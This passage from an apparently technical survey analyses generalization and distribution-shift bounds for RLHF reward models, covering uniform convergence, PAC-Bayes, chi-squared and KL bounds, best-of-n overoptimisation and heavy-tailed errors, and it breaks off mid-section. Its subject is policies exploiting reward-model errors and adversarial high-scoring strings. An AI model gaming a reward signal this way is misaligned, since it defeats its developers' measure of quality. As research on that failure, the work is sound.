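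In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how two such bounds change with the number of training examples, m. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training data by a wide margin. Test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error by a factor of 3.3 and raises the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. The mismatch was smaller with larger training batches.

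They then asked whether a better choice of class could make the method work, and constructed an example in which no choice does. The example uses a linear classifier, but it translates directly into preference pairs. Let z again be the feature difference for a pair. One part of z is a fixed signal of length 2/√m. The other part is Gaussian noise in D dimensions, where D is much larger than m, and its squared length is about 32. Training takes a single gradient step from zero, so the weights are the sum of the training differences, w = Σ zᵢ.

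On a fresh pair, the signal adds m × 4/m = 4 to the score difference w·z. The noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/D), or about 1 if D = 1,000m, so the model ranks only about 4 fresh pairs in 100,000 wrongly. On a training pair, the score difference is about 36, because w contains that pair's own noise, which adds its squared length of 32. If we reverse the noise in every training pair, the signal still adds 4 but the noise subtracts 32, so the model ranks every reversed pair wrongly.

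Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is just as likely as the original. If a uniform bound fails on at most a quarter of all samples, then for at least half of them it holds on both the sample and its reversal. But the model trained on the sample has an error near 0 under P and an error of 1 on the reversal, so the bound cannot be much below 1. This holds even if the class contains only the models this training procedure returns, all of which rank fresh pairs almost perfectly.

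The theorem applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the deviation in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, a family described below, become nearly vacuous in their examples. They leave open whether the same problem affects purely one-sided bounds, which existing techniques do not readily provide, or networks trained with explicit regularisation. The theorem also does not imply that uniform convergence fails for every network. As evidence that it can fail for ordinary networks, they trained a two-layer network to distinguish two classes of points on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The network classified new points well, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, it misclassified all of them.

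Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that one can apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a simpler predictor tied to the trained one, and bound the difference between the two separately. In the preference example, the obvious surrogate is the model with its noise weights set to zero. Its signal weights are the same for every sample, so the class has one member and Hoeffding's inequality suffices. The difference on fresh pairs is the small noise term calculated above. This is a good answer in principle, but here it relies on knowing the noise distribution, and nobody has comparable knowledge about human preferences.

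### Bounds from short descriptions

Compression offers another way to get a bound from a very large class. Before seeing the data, developers fix a code that gives each possible reward model a description in bits, with no description forming the beginning of another. They allot a model with a b-bit description a share 2⁻ᵇ of the permitted failure probability δ. The shares add up to at most δ, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model r satisfies

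L(P, r) ≤ L(S, r) + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2m),

for any loss between 0 and 1. Storing 3 million parameters at 16 bits each takes 48 million bits, which makes the last term 13.6 for 90,000 comparisons. To bring it below 0.1, the description would have to be shorter than about 2,600 bits. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise the idea to distributions over models. They replace b·ln 2 with the KL divergence between a distribution chosen after training and one fixed beforehand.

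This approach has produced non-vacuous bounds for very large language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2023) gave the first such bounds for pretrained models, by restricting training to a small number of directions in parameter space. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters by treating individual tokens, rather than whole documents, as data points. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) derived bounds that improve as models and datasets grow together.

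*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest current bounds for billion-parameter models. A student model generates candidates for its own training samples from a known random seed, and a teacher model selects some of them. The description of the trained student records only which samples the teacher selected, which takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. The description's length does not depend directly on the number of parameters, and is about 1 bit per parameter for models trained with the best balance of size and data.

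These results concern next-token prediction, for which data are abundant. A billion-bit description would still give a term of 62 with 90,000 comparisons. But a reward model usually starts from a pretrained network, and only the change made with preference data needs to be described. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to models that classify responses as safe or unsafe. The most extreme version adjusts an 8-billion-parameter model using one 2-bit number in each of its 32 layers and a shared 16-bit scale, 80 bits in total. With 90,000 labelled examples, the bound on the error rate is then about 2 percentage points above the training error. Storing a separate scale for every layer would take 576 bits and raise the gap to nearly 5 points.

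Lamb and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds across five such models and four benchmarks. The argument would work for pairwise accuracy too, since that also has a loss between 0 and 1. It avoids Nagarajan and Kolter's problem because the compressed model is the one that developers deploy; their example suggests that compression may help precisely by removing the noise a network picks up from its training sample. It is less clear that 80 bits could teach a model what people prefer, because the safety models were already good at their task. The certificate also assumes that the prompts, the generating model and its settings all stay fixed, and developers must recompute it if they change. (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses compression to bound the policy's own sampling gap.)

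### Two attempts at bounds for reward models

Bounds written specifically for reward models often include a complexity term that is hard to compute, and leave it unevaluated. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, gives a Rademacher bound for general parameterised rewards without computing the complexity of the class. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that such bounds are meaningless when the complexity is unknown, and bound the error in the parameters instead.

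Let Δ be the difference between the learned parameters and the true ones. For each training pair, take the gradient of the reward difference with respect to the parameters, and let Σ be the average over pairs of this gradient times its transpose. In the simplest case, where the reward is linear in d parameters, the bound is

√(ΔᵀΣΔ) ≤ (1/ζ) · √((d + 2√(d·ln(2/δ)) + 2·ln(2/δ))/m),

where ζ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences, and is at most 1/4. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the training pairs. For nonlinear models, Chen and colleagues prove a more complicated bound that also tends to zero as m grows, which an earlier bound of this type did not. They assume independent pairs, Bradley–Terry preferences, a true reward that lies within the class, and limits on the size of the parameters, the rewards and their derivatives.

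The result removes the complexity term but keeps √(d/m). With 3 million parameters and 90,000 comparisons, the right-hand side is at least 23, on a scale where a reward difference of 3 means 95% agreement. More seriously, the theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to be positive, and Chen and colleagues call the bound "empty" if that eigenvalue is zero. Each pair contributes a matrix of rank 1, so the eigenvalue is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. In a standard transformer it is zero however many comparisons there are, because doubling an attention layer's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves every score unchanged.

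Their experiment is much smaller and uses a simulated running robot and a reward model with 84 parameters. After training on 100 comparisons, they added 50 trajectories, chosen either at random or to increase the smallest eigenvalue. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with random selection and to 96% with eigenvalue-based selection. This is decent evidence that the eigenvalue helps select data, but it does not make the bound informative for a language model.

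In *VeriBound*, Rahman and Alsharari (2026) give a PAC-Bayes bound for process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Their bound on the test error is the sum of the training error, the rate of wrong labels, two terms for the difference between training and test tasks, a PAC-Bayes term and twice the Rademacher complexity of the class. Including the last term defeats the usual purpose of PAC-Bayes, which is to avoid a penalty for the complexity of the whole class. They base the model on an 8-billion-parameter network but report no value for the PAC-Bayes term or the Rademacher complexity.

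The paper's reported numbers are inconsistent with its theorem. The theorem adds the full divergence between training and test tasks to other non-negative terms, so the bound should be at least 0.30 when the divergence is 0.30, but the paper gives 0.252. The paper also reports that removing terms from the bound widens the gap between the bound and the observed error, when the gap should narrow. One row of results lists an error of 8.2% alongside an accuracy of 78.6%. Until these discrepancies are explained, the paper gives no reason to believe that anyone has a non-vacuous bound for a process reward model.

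### Measuring the gap with fresh comparisons

Developers can estimate the sampling gap without uniform convergence bounds by testing the finished reward model on fresh comparisons from the training distribution. With 10,000 comparisons, the size of Gao and colleagues' validation set, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality puts the model's true accuracy within about 1.4 percentage points of its test accuracy at 95% confidence, however many parameters it has. Training accuracy is known exactly, so the estimate of the gap has the same margin of error. If developers use the same test set to choose among 100 versions of the model, a union bound widens the margin to only 2.0 points.

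Lamb and colleagues object that held-out labels can be expensive and that a test result gives little insight into why a model generalises. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to doubt the measurement. During the first epoch, or pass through the data, the expected loss can even be estimated without held-out labels. Each new batch is a fresh sample until the model trains on it, so the loss just before each update is an unbiased estimate of the current model's expected loss.

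Reward models can overfit in later epochs. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a 6-billion-parameter reward model. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs. A bound based on the capacity of the model class could not have predicted when this would happen, because the class doesn't change during training. Qiu and colleagues' code length does predict gradual overfitting when language models train repeatedly on the same data.

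### Rarely compared responses

In the padded-response example, a small average error ruined the policy. Zhu and colleagues show how a single unlucky label can produce such an error, using an example with three possible responses. Response A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, raising C's score always reduces the training loss, so fully minimising the loss pushes C's score infinitely far above A's. A policy that maximises the learned score then always produces C and earns a true reward of 0.

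The mistake would barely reduce pairwise accuracy. If fresh comparisons come in the same proportions, ranking C above A lowers expected accuracy by (0.73 − 0.27)/1,001, or 0.046 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the margin of error with 10,000 test comparisons. The logistic loss is more sensitive, and is infinite if the score is infinite. But if developers cap reward differences at 3, the mistake adds only 0.0017 nats to the average loss. Such a mistake is more likely when there are many rare responses. If ten responses like C are each compared with A once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%.

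This error comes from the finite sample. With 90,000 comparisons in the same proportions, about 90 would pair A with C, and C would almost never win a majority of those. In open-ended text, though, some kinds of response will be rare in any dataset developers can afford.

The example also suggests why stopping early helps. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, one gradient step makes each score proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. If A beats B 731 times out of 1,000 and loses once to C, this difference is 461 for A and 1 for C. C's single lucky win has almost no effect until training runs long enough to fit it.

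Their method, iterative data smoothing, aims to keep this protection while training for longer. After each epoch it moves every label y, initially 1 or 0, part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

y ← (1 − β)·y + β·σ(r(a) − r(a′)).

For a pair with many comparisons, the scores approach the values that the data support before the labels have changed much. For a pair with few comparisons, the scores hardly move, so the label drifts towards ½ and training on the pair no longer pushes the scores apart. The step sizes and the stopping time matter because the procedure's only fixed point gives all responses the same score.

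In the neural experiments, the test loss kept falling under iterative data smoothing. Zhu and colleagues then optimised a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint from each method. The true reward, as measured by the 6-billion-parameter model, began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training did not significantly reduce test accuracy, but the two policies still differed significantly in true reward.

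That second result fits the three-response example, but it does not establish that rare comparisons were the cause. Smoothing also tends to shrink differences in reward, and with a fixed KL penalty, smaller differences alone may have kept the policy closer to its reference. Zhu and colleagues call the handling of rare comparisons the root cause of overoptimisation, but they concede that bias in the preference data may contribute as well as variance.

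## What happens when the policy's outputs differ from the training data

Developers who know a reward model's exact error under the training distribution P still need to know its error under the policy distribution Q. The standard bounds on the error under Q combine the error under P with a measure of how far Q is from P. They hold for any reward model, regardless of training method, and contain no measure of capacity.

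The reward model's error e(x, y) is its score minus the true reward. The average error on the policy's own outputs, E_Q[e], is how much the score overstates the true reward there on average. The average squared error is L(Q) = E_Q[e²], and |E_Q[e]| is at most √L(Q).

### Reweighting errors by the density ratio

Let w(x, y) be the density ratio, the probability of a prompt and response under Q divided by their probability under P. An average under Q is then a weighted average under P, so E_Q[f] = E_P[w·f] for any function f. If w never exceeds some number W,

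L(Q) = E_P[w·e²] ≤ W · L(P).

The transfer gap is therefore at most (W − 1)·L(P). In the running example, the reference policy pads one response in a thousand, and the reward model scores padded responses at 1 although their true reward is 0. If the optimised policy produces only padded responses, w is 1,000 on those responses and 0 elsewhere. Since L(P) is 0.001, the bound on L(Q) is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which equals the actual error.

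A single response can determine W, however rarely the policy produces it. A policy that raises the probability of one response from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, and otherwise hardly changes, has W equal to a million. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that depends on an average instead:

|E_Q[e]| = |E_P[w·e]| ≤ √E_P[w²] · √E_P[e²] = C · √L(P).

The coverage coefficient C is the root-mean-square of the density ratio w under P. It equals √(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under P. For the policy that made one response a million times more likely, E_P[w²] is about 2, so C is only about 1.4.

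For the policy that always pads, E_P[w²] = 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. The bound is √1000 × √0.001 = 1, which again equals the actual error. Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when the error is proportional to the density ratio, and here both are zero except on padded responses. No bound that uses only C and L(P) could be smaller here. A better guarantee would need information about which responses the reward model scores wrongly.

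### KL divergence and sub-Gaussian errors

Developers usually monitor the KL divergence, since the training objective penalises it. A bound in terms of KL follows from the exact solution for the optimised policy. Put λe in place of the reward and set β = 1. The policy that maximises λE_Q[e] − KL(Q ‖ P) is the exponentially tilted one, and the maximum is log E_P[exp(λe)]. Every other policy does no better, so for every Q and every λ > 0,

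λ·E_Q[e] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + log E_P[exp(λe)].

The error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log E_P[exp(λ(e − E_P[e]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Substituting this and dividing by λ gives

E_Q[e] − E_P[e] ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same inequality for the score itself, where σ describes the spread of scores under the reference policy. Gao and colleagues had found that scores rise roughly in proportion to √KL. Mroueh concludes that no alignment algorithm could improve on this dependence unless the scores under the reference policy have heavier tails.

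In the running example, the error is 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.032, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.27, because the condition has to allow for rare, large errors. For best-of-n, the density ratio is at most n and E_P[w²] is at most n²/(2n − 1). Mroueh shows that the KL divergence is still at most log n − (n − 1)/n when scores tie, as they do for padded responses. The next table compares the bounds for the running example.

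| Policy | Actual mean error | Density-ratio bound | Chi-squared bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 25 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Best of 100 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Padded responses only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The density-ratio bound applies to the squared error, which equals the mean error here because every error is 0 or 1. All three bounds are tight for the policy that only pads. At n = 25 the KL bound is more than twenty times too large, because best-of-25's 2.3 nats of KL divergence come mostly from choosing better ordinary responses. The bound must also hold for a policy whose 2.3 nats come entirely from padding, and that policy would pad 43% of the time.

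The KL bound also tightens only slightly when more data reduces the reward model's average error, unless the data also removes the rare large errors. If the reference policy padded one response in a million instead of one in a thousand, L(P) would fall by a factor of 1,000, but σ would fall only from 0.27 to 0.19.

The chi-squared bound has the opposite weakness, because density ratios multiply along a response. Suppose a policy's squared ratio averages 1.1 at each token, regardless of the preceding tokens. Over 200 tokens, E_P[w²] is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, so C is about 14,000. The KL divergence is only about 10 nats, which gives a KL bound of 4.5σ. For long responses, C is therefore much larger than the values best-of-n produces, and the chi-squared bound is useful only if the reward model's error under P is tiny.

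### A guarantee with three separate terms

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses the chi-squared bound as one part of a guarantee for a policy's measured performance. Developers can compute the average score minus an estimated KL penalty over N prompts, with K responses to each. The estimate uses each response's log ratio, log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), clipped to lie between −τ and τ so that a few extreme responses do not dominate the average. Developers want to know the expected true reward minus the exact KL penalty.

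Tang and colleagues split the difference between the two into a sampling error from the finite number of prompts and responses, a reward shift error from using the learned reward in place of the true one, and a clipping error. The exact penalty cancels out of the reward shift error, which leaves |E_Q[e]|. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy fixed in advance, the total is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

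(1 + 2βτ)·(√(ln(4/δ)/2N) + √(ln(4/δ)/2NK)) + C·√L(P) + β·E_Q[excess of |log ratio| over τ].

For the policy that only pads, with β = 0.1, τ = 10, 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, the sampling term is 0.067 at 95% confidence. The clipping term is zero because every log ratio is 6.9. The reward shift term is 1.

Developers normally choose the policy after seeing evaluation results, so Tang and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes version. Its complexity term, a KL divergence between distributions over policy parameters, appears only inside the square roots of the sampling error. If developers pick the best of 100 checkpoints, the KL divergence is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, and the sampling term rises from 0.067 to 0.099, while the reward shift term stays at 1.

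This complexity term measures the policy's flexibility relative to the evaluation prompts. The reward model's capacity and the number of preference pairs affect the guarantee only through L(P). Tang and colleagues assume that L(P) is finite and note that developers typically cannot observe it from pairwise labels. A uniform convergence bound for the reward model would help to control L(P), and C would then multiply the square root of L(P). Collecting more evaluation prompts would make the sampling term as small as desired without changing C or L(P).

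Tang and colleagues also bound C by the product of one factor for prompts and another for the policy. The prompt factor can exceed 1 even if the policy never changes. Suppose coding prompts make up 1% of the preference data but 25% of the prompts in use, and the mix is otherwise the same. The root-mean-square ratio of prompt probabilities is 2.6. The remedy for this error is preference data on different prompts, and a stronger KL penalty would not reduce it.

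### Best-of-n reaches the worst case

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that the density ratio of best-of-n is at most n for any reward model. Drawing n responses from the reference policy and choosing one uniformly at random reproduces the reference policy. Whenever a particular response is among the draws, random choice returns it with probability at least 1/n, and best-of-n returns it with probability at most 1. Best-of-n therefore makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The average size of the error under best-of-n is then at most √n·ε, where ε = √L(P) is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy.

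Huang and colleagues use this to bound the shortfall in true reward compared with any other policy π*. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a single prompt, the shortfall is at most, up to constants,

A·log(1/ε)/n + √n·ε,

where A is the average of π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over responses drawn from π*, the square of the coverage coefficient for π*. The condition is that n be at least of order A·log(1/ε). The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*. The second term rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. Together they give the rise and fall of true reward that defines overoptimisation.

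The second term could have been an artefact of the proof. To show that it is not, Huang and colleagues construct, for each n, a case in which best-of-n loses an amount of order √n·ε. There are three possible responses, and the comparison policy always gives the good one. With n = 100, ε² = 0.001 and a good response that has probability 0.1, the construction looks like this:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Score |
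|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.895 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.100 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Overrated | 0.005 | 0.68 | 1 |

The squared error is 0.07² on the good response and 0.32² on the overrated one. Weighted by probability, each contributes 0.0005, for a total of 0.001. Best-of-100 returns the overrated response whenever it appears in the sample, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. The expected true reward is 0.88 at n = 100, compared with 0.93 at n = 40 and 0.69 at n = 1,000. The loss at n = 100 relative to the good response is 0.12, about two fifths of the upper bound of 0.32.

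As n grows, the construction makes the overrated response rarer, with probability 1/(2n), and makes its error larger. The lower bound therefore describes the worst reward model for each n. With a single fixed reward model, the loss of true reward need not keep growing in proportion to √n, and in the table this loss can never exceed 0.32. But developers who know only ε cannot rule out the worst case at the n they have chosen.

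Tuning n carefully does not remove the problem either. Huang and colleagues prove that the smallest shortfall best-of-n can guarantee is of order ε^(2/3), or about 0.1 here if one ignores constants and logarithms. No method using the same reward model can guarantee a shortfall below order ε, or about 0.03. Their pessimistic alternative reaches this limit, up to constants, by sampling responses with probability proportional to π₀(y | x)·max(0, score − λ), a form of chi-squared regularisation. The threshold λ sets how cautious the method is. Drawing more candidates does not weaken its guarantee. In experiments on school-level mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the pessimistic method did not fall.

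### When a small KL divergence limits nothing

The bound σ√(2·KL) requires the scores under the reference policy to have thin tails. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. They prove that if the scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any chosen score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy has an average score above that score and a KL divergence below that limit.

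The proof raises the total probability of values above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the mean, since each of those values exceeds t. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as t grows.

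Suppose, for instance, that under the reference policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1, so its mean is 1.5. Errors above 1,000 then have probability 10⁻⁹, and a policy that raises this to 1% has a mean error of about 16.5 and a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Another policy raises the probability of errors above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. Its mean error is also about 16.5, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the mean by at most about 0.02.

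These errors satisfy the moment conditions that the Glivenko–Cantelli and Donsker theorems place on an envelope, since their mean square is 3. The sample average of such an error converges at the usual 1/√m rate under P, yet no KL limit restrains its average under Q. The moment conditions correspond to different bounds on the error under Q:

| Property of the error under P | Where the classical theorems use it | Bound on the error under Q that it supports |
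|---|---|---|
| Finite mean | Glivenko–Cantelli envelope | Maximum density ratio |
| Finite second moment | Donsker envelope | Chi-squared |
| Finite exponential moment | Not needed | KL |
| Bounded | Convergence at a common rate for all distributions | Total variation |

The chi-squared bound still holds in the heavy-tailed example, because C grows as the KL divergence shrinks. It is 316 for the policy at 0.15 nats and 10,000 for the one at 0.0003 nats. Multiplying these values by the root-mean-square error of 1.7 gives bounds of about 550 and 17,000, which are too loose to be useful when the mean error is 16.5.

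Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for adversarial strings with high scores. The best scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would raise its mean score by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from the chat model would rise by about 13 nats. This is reasonable evidence that those models did not have heavy tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings and the tests measured the models' scores, not their errors.

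Thin tails do not prevent overoptimisation. The padded-response error never exceeds 1, yet the true reward still falls to zero. When tails are thin, the outcome depends on how the error is related to the true reward. If the two are independent and both have normal-like tails, the exponential tilt exp((true reward + error)/β) splits into a separate factor for each, so lowering β shifts the policy towards higher true reward whatever it does to the error. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the error depends on the true reward, even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In their example, the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and normal errors with variance 4 are added only to responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. Nearly all responses with very high scores are then mediocre ones with large errors, and the average true reward of responses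 above a score threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a dependence of this sort explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall.

### Measuring the shift with the function class

None of the bounds so far uses the function class, so they treat every difference between P and Q as a possible source of error. Best-of-25 has a total variation distance of 0.84 from the reference policy, so some set of responses is 84 percentage points more likely under best-of-25 than under the reference policy. Yet in the running example, the mean error under best-of-25 is only 0.025. The strongest argument for uniform convergence is that its bounds can leave out differences that no model in the class could detect, and the remaining differences can be estimated without new labels.

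Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, developed this approach for classifiers. To apply it to reward models, let each input be a pair of responses and let a classifier h predict which one people prefer. Write L(P, h) and L(Q, h) for its error rates under the two distributions. The discrepancy between P and Q is

D = max over h, h′ in the class of |Q(h and h′ disagree) − P(h and h′ disagree)|.

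Let h* be the classifier in the class with the smallest combined error on both distributions, and let J = L(P, h*) + L(Q, h*) be that joint error. Error rates obey the triangle inequality, so

L(Q, h) ≤ Q(h and h* disagree) + L(Q, h*)
≤ P(h and h* disagree) + D + L(Q, h*)
≤ L(P, h) + L(P, h*) + D + L(Q, h*)
= L(P, h) + D + J.

Whether two classifiers disagree on a pair does not depend on what people prefer. Developers can therefore estimate D from unlabelled outputs of the two policies, which cost only computing time. Uniform convergence guarantees the estimate. Ben-David and colleagues show that, with m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the estimate understates D by at most

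4·√((2d·ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′),

where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible pattern of labels. With d = 10 and a million inputs from each policy, this is 0.07 at 95% confidence. With d = 1,000 it is 0.68, and getting it down to 0.08 takes 100 million inputs from each. That is a lot of text, but nobody has to label it. The term sup |Pf − Qf|, which no number of comparisons from P could reduce, at least becomes measurable.

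*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the discrepancy to other losses, including squared error, and uses Rademacher complexity to bound the error in estimating it. For linear models with weights of norm at most 1, the discrepancy in squared error is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of M_Q − M_P, where M_P and M_Q are the averages of the feature vector times its transpose under P and Q. If the true reward belongs to the class, as in the running example, the transfer gap is at most this discrepancy, with no joint-error term.

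For the policy that only pads, the formula gives 2.56, while the squared error actually rises by 1. For best-of-25, it gives 0.32, while the error rises by 0.024. Almost all of that 0.32 comes from a harmless change: best-of-25 favours ordinary responses of high quality, and two models that score quality in opposite directions disagree more on those than on average responses. At least one of the two would fit the training data badly, but the discrepancy covers every pair of models in the class.

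An obvious improvement is to fix one model in the pair. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, take the trained classifier and search for a critic, a second classifier that agrees with it on the training distribution but disagrees on the new one. If the true labels differ from the trained classifier by no more than the worst critic does, the transfer gap is at most the amount by which that critic's disagreement increases from the training distribution to the new one. On a wide range of image benchmarks, the bound almost always held and was non-trivial even when accuracy fell by 70 percentage points. It is also easier to calculate, because maximising over all pairs of models is intractable (*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, 2025).

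In the running example, the method would give a good warning. If the search started from the faulty reward model, it could find the true reward as the critic, since the two agree on 99.8% of pairs from the reference policy and disagree on every pair of a padded and an ordinary response. The bound on the error rate for those mixed pairs would be 100%, which is the actual error rate. But if the trained model had been the true reward, the faulty model would have served as the critic, and the bound would still have been close to 100%. The search shows that agreement on ordinary pairs does not determine how to score padded responses, so new labels are needed to tell which model is right.

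### What unlabelled outputs cannot reveal

The joint error J has the same problem, because estimating it requires labels for the policy's outputs, which developers lack. Mansour and colleagues prove a version of the bound that replaces J with the disagreement between the best model for P and the best model for Q, plus the error of the best model for Q. This version can be up to three times tighter, but finding the best model for Q also requires labels from Q.

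It is reasonable to assume that J is small when people judge familiar and unfamiliar responses by the same standards and the class is rich enough to express those standards. But a rich class tends to make D large. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that bounds of this kind are always vacuous if the class can perfectly separate inputs from the two distributions. A neural reward model can probably represent a function that separates a heavily optimised policy's outputs from its reference's, since consistent differences in length or format would be enough.

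A small class makes D small only by excluding some possible preferences. If every model in the class ignores padding, no two of them can disagree about it, so padding adds nothing to D. But if people dislike padding, no model in the class ranks padded responses correctly, and the resulting error counts towards J. The unlabelled outputs look the same whether people like or dislike padding, so any bound based on those outputs must either allow for both possibilities or assume one is false. Rosenfeld and Garg state the general principle that no bound on error under distribution shift can hold without assumptions.

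The labelled comparisons can also miss rare failures. As calculated earlier, 90,000 comparisons have a 0.84 probability of containing no example of a one-in-a-million type of failure. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 1.5 million comparisons. There may also be many such types. If there were 1,000, each with a one-in-a-million probability, the 90,000 comparisons would contain examples of only about 165. An optimised policy can fail by exploiting just one type that the reward model overrates. If the policy moves all its probability to that type, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats and C is 1,000, which is just enough to turn a root-mean-square error of 0.001 into an error of 1.

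A sup-norm guarantee, which bounds the reward model's error on every response, would avoid the problem. If the score is within ε of the true reward for every response, then E_Q[|e|] is at most ε for every policy distribution Q, and the policy with the highest expected score has an expected true reward within 2ε of the best possible. This result holds without a coverage coefficient, KL limit or joint-error term.

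The amount of data developers need depends on how much they can assume about the true reward. Suppose each response has ten features between 0 and 1, and the reward can change by no more than the largest change in any feature. To know the reward everywhere to within about 0.1, developers would need data in every cell of a grid with spacing 0.1. The grid has 10¹⁰ cells, and the 180,000 responses in 90,000 comparisons can reach at most 0.002% of them. In practice they would reach fewer, because the reference policy repeatedly produces similar responses.

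Stronger assumptions reduce the number of comparisons needed but still require coverage. If the true reward is linear in the features, accurate weights give accurate scores everywhere, including on unseen responses, but estimating the weights is difficult. In the running example, only 0.2% of pairs contain exactly one padded response, so the average of each pair's feature difference times its transpose has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.0013. An error in the weights can therefore be up to 28 times as large as the root-mean-square error in reward differences that it causes under P, close to the factor of √1000 (about 32) in the chi-squared bound. Mansour and colleagues prove a result for kernel methods that also holds at every input, but it limits only how far a model trained on P can differ from one trained on Q with the same labelling rule. This limit is proportional to the square root of the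 discrepancy, so it too weakens as the policy moves away from the training data.

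## What happens when the policy is selected by the reward model's own errors

A policy can move far from its reference without the reward model overrating its outputs any more than before. Suppose annotators read 1,000 responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest true reward. Their choices differ from the reference policy by 5.9 nats of KL divergence, just as in best-of-1,000 sampling with a reward model. But if the reward model's errors are independent of the true reward, the average error on the chosen responses is the same as on all responses. Selecting by the reward model's score raises the average error, because a response can earn a high score through high quality or through a large positive error.

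Because the density ratio w averages 1 under the training distribution P, the change in the mean error is a covariance:

E_Q[e] − E_P[e] = Cov_P(w, e) = ρ · √(E_P[w²] − 1) · SD_P(e),

where SD_P(e) is the standard deviation of the error under P and ρ is the correlation between the density ratio and the error. The square root gives the size of the distribution shift. The correlation describes selection, meaning how strongly the policy favours responses that the reward model overrates. The chi-squared bound allows for the worst case, ρ = 1.

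### Independent errors inflate the score but do not cause a decline

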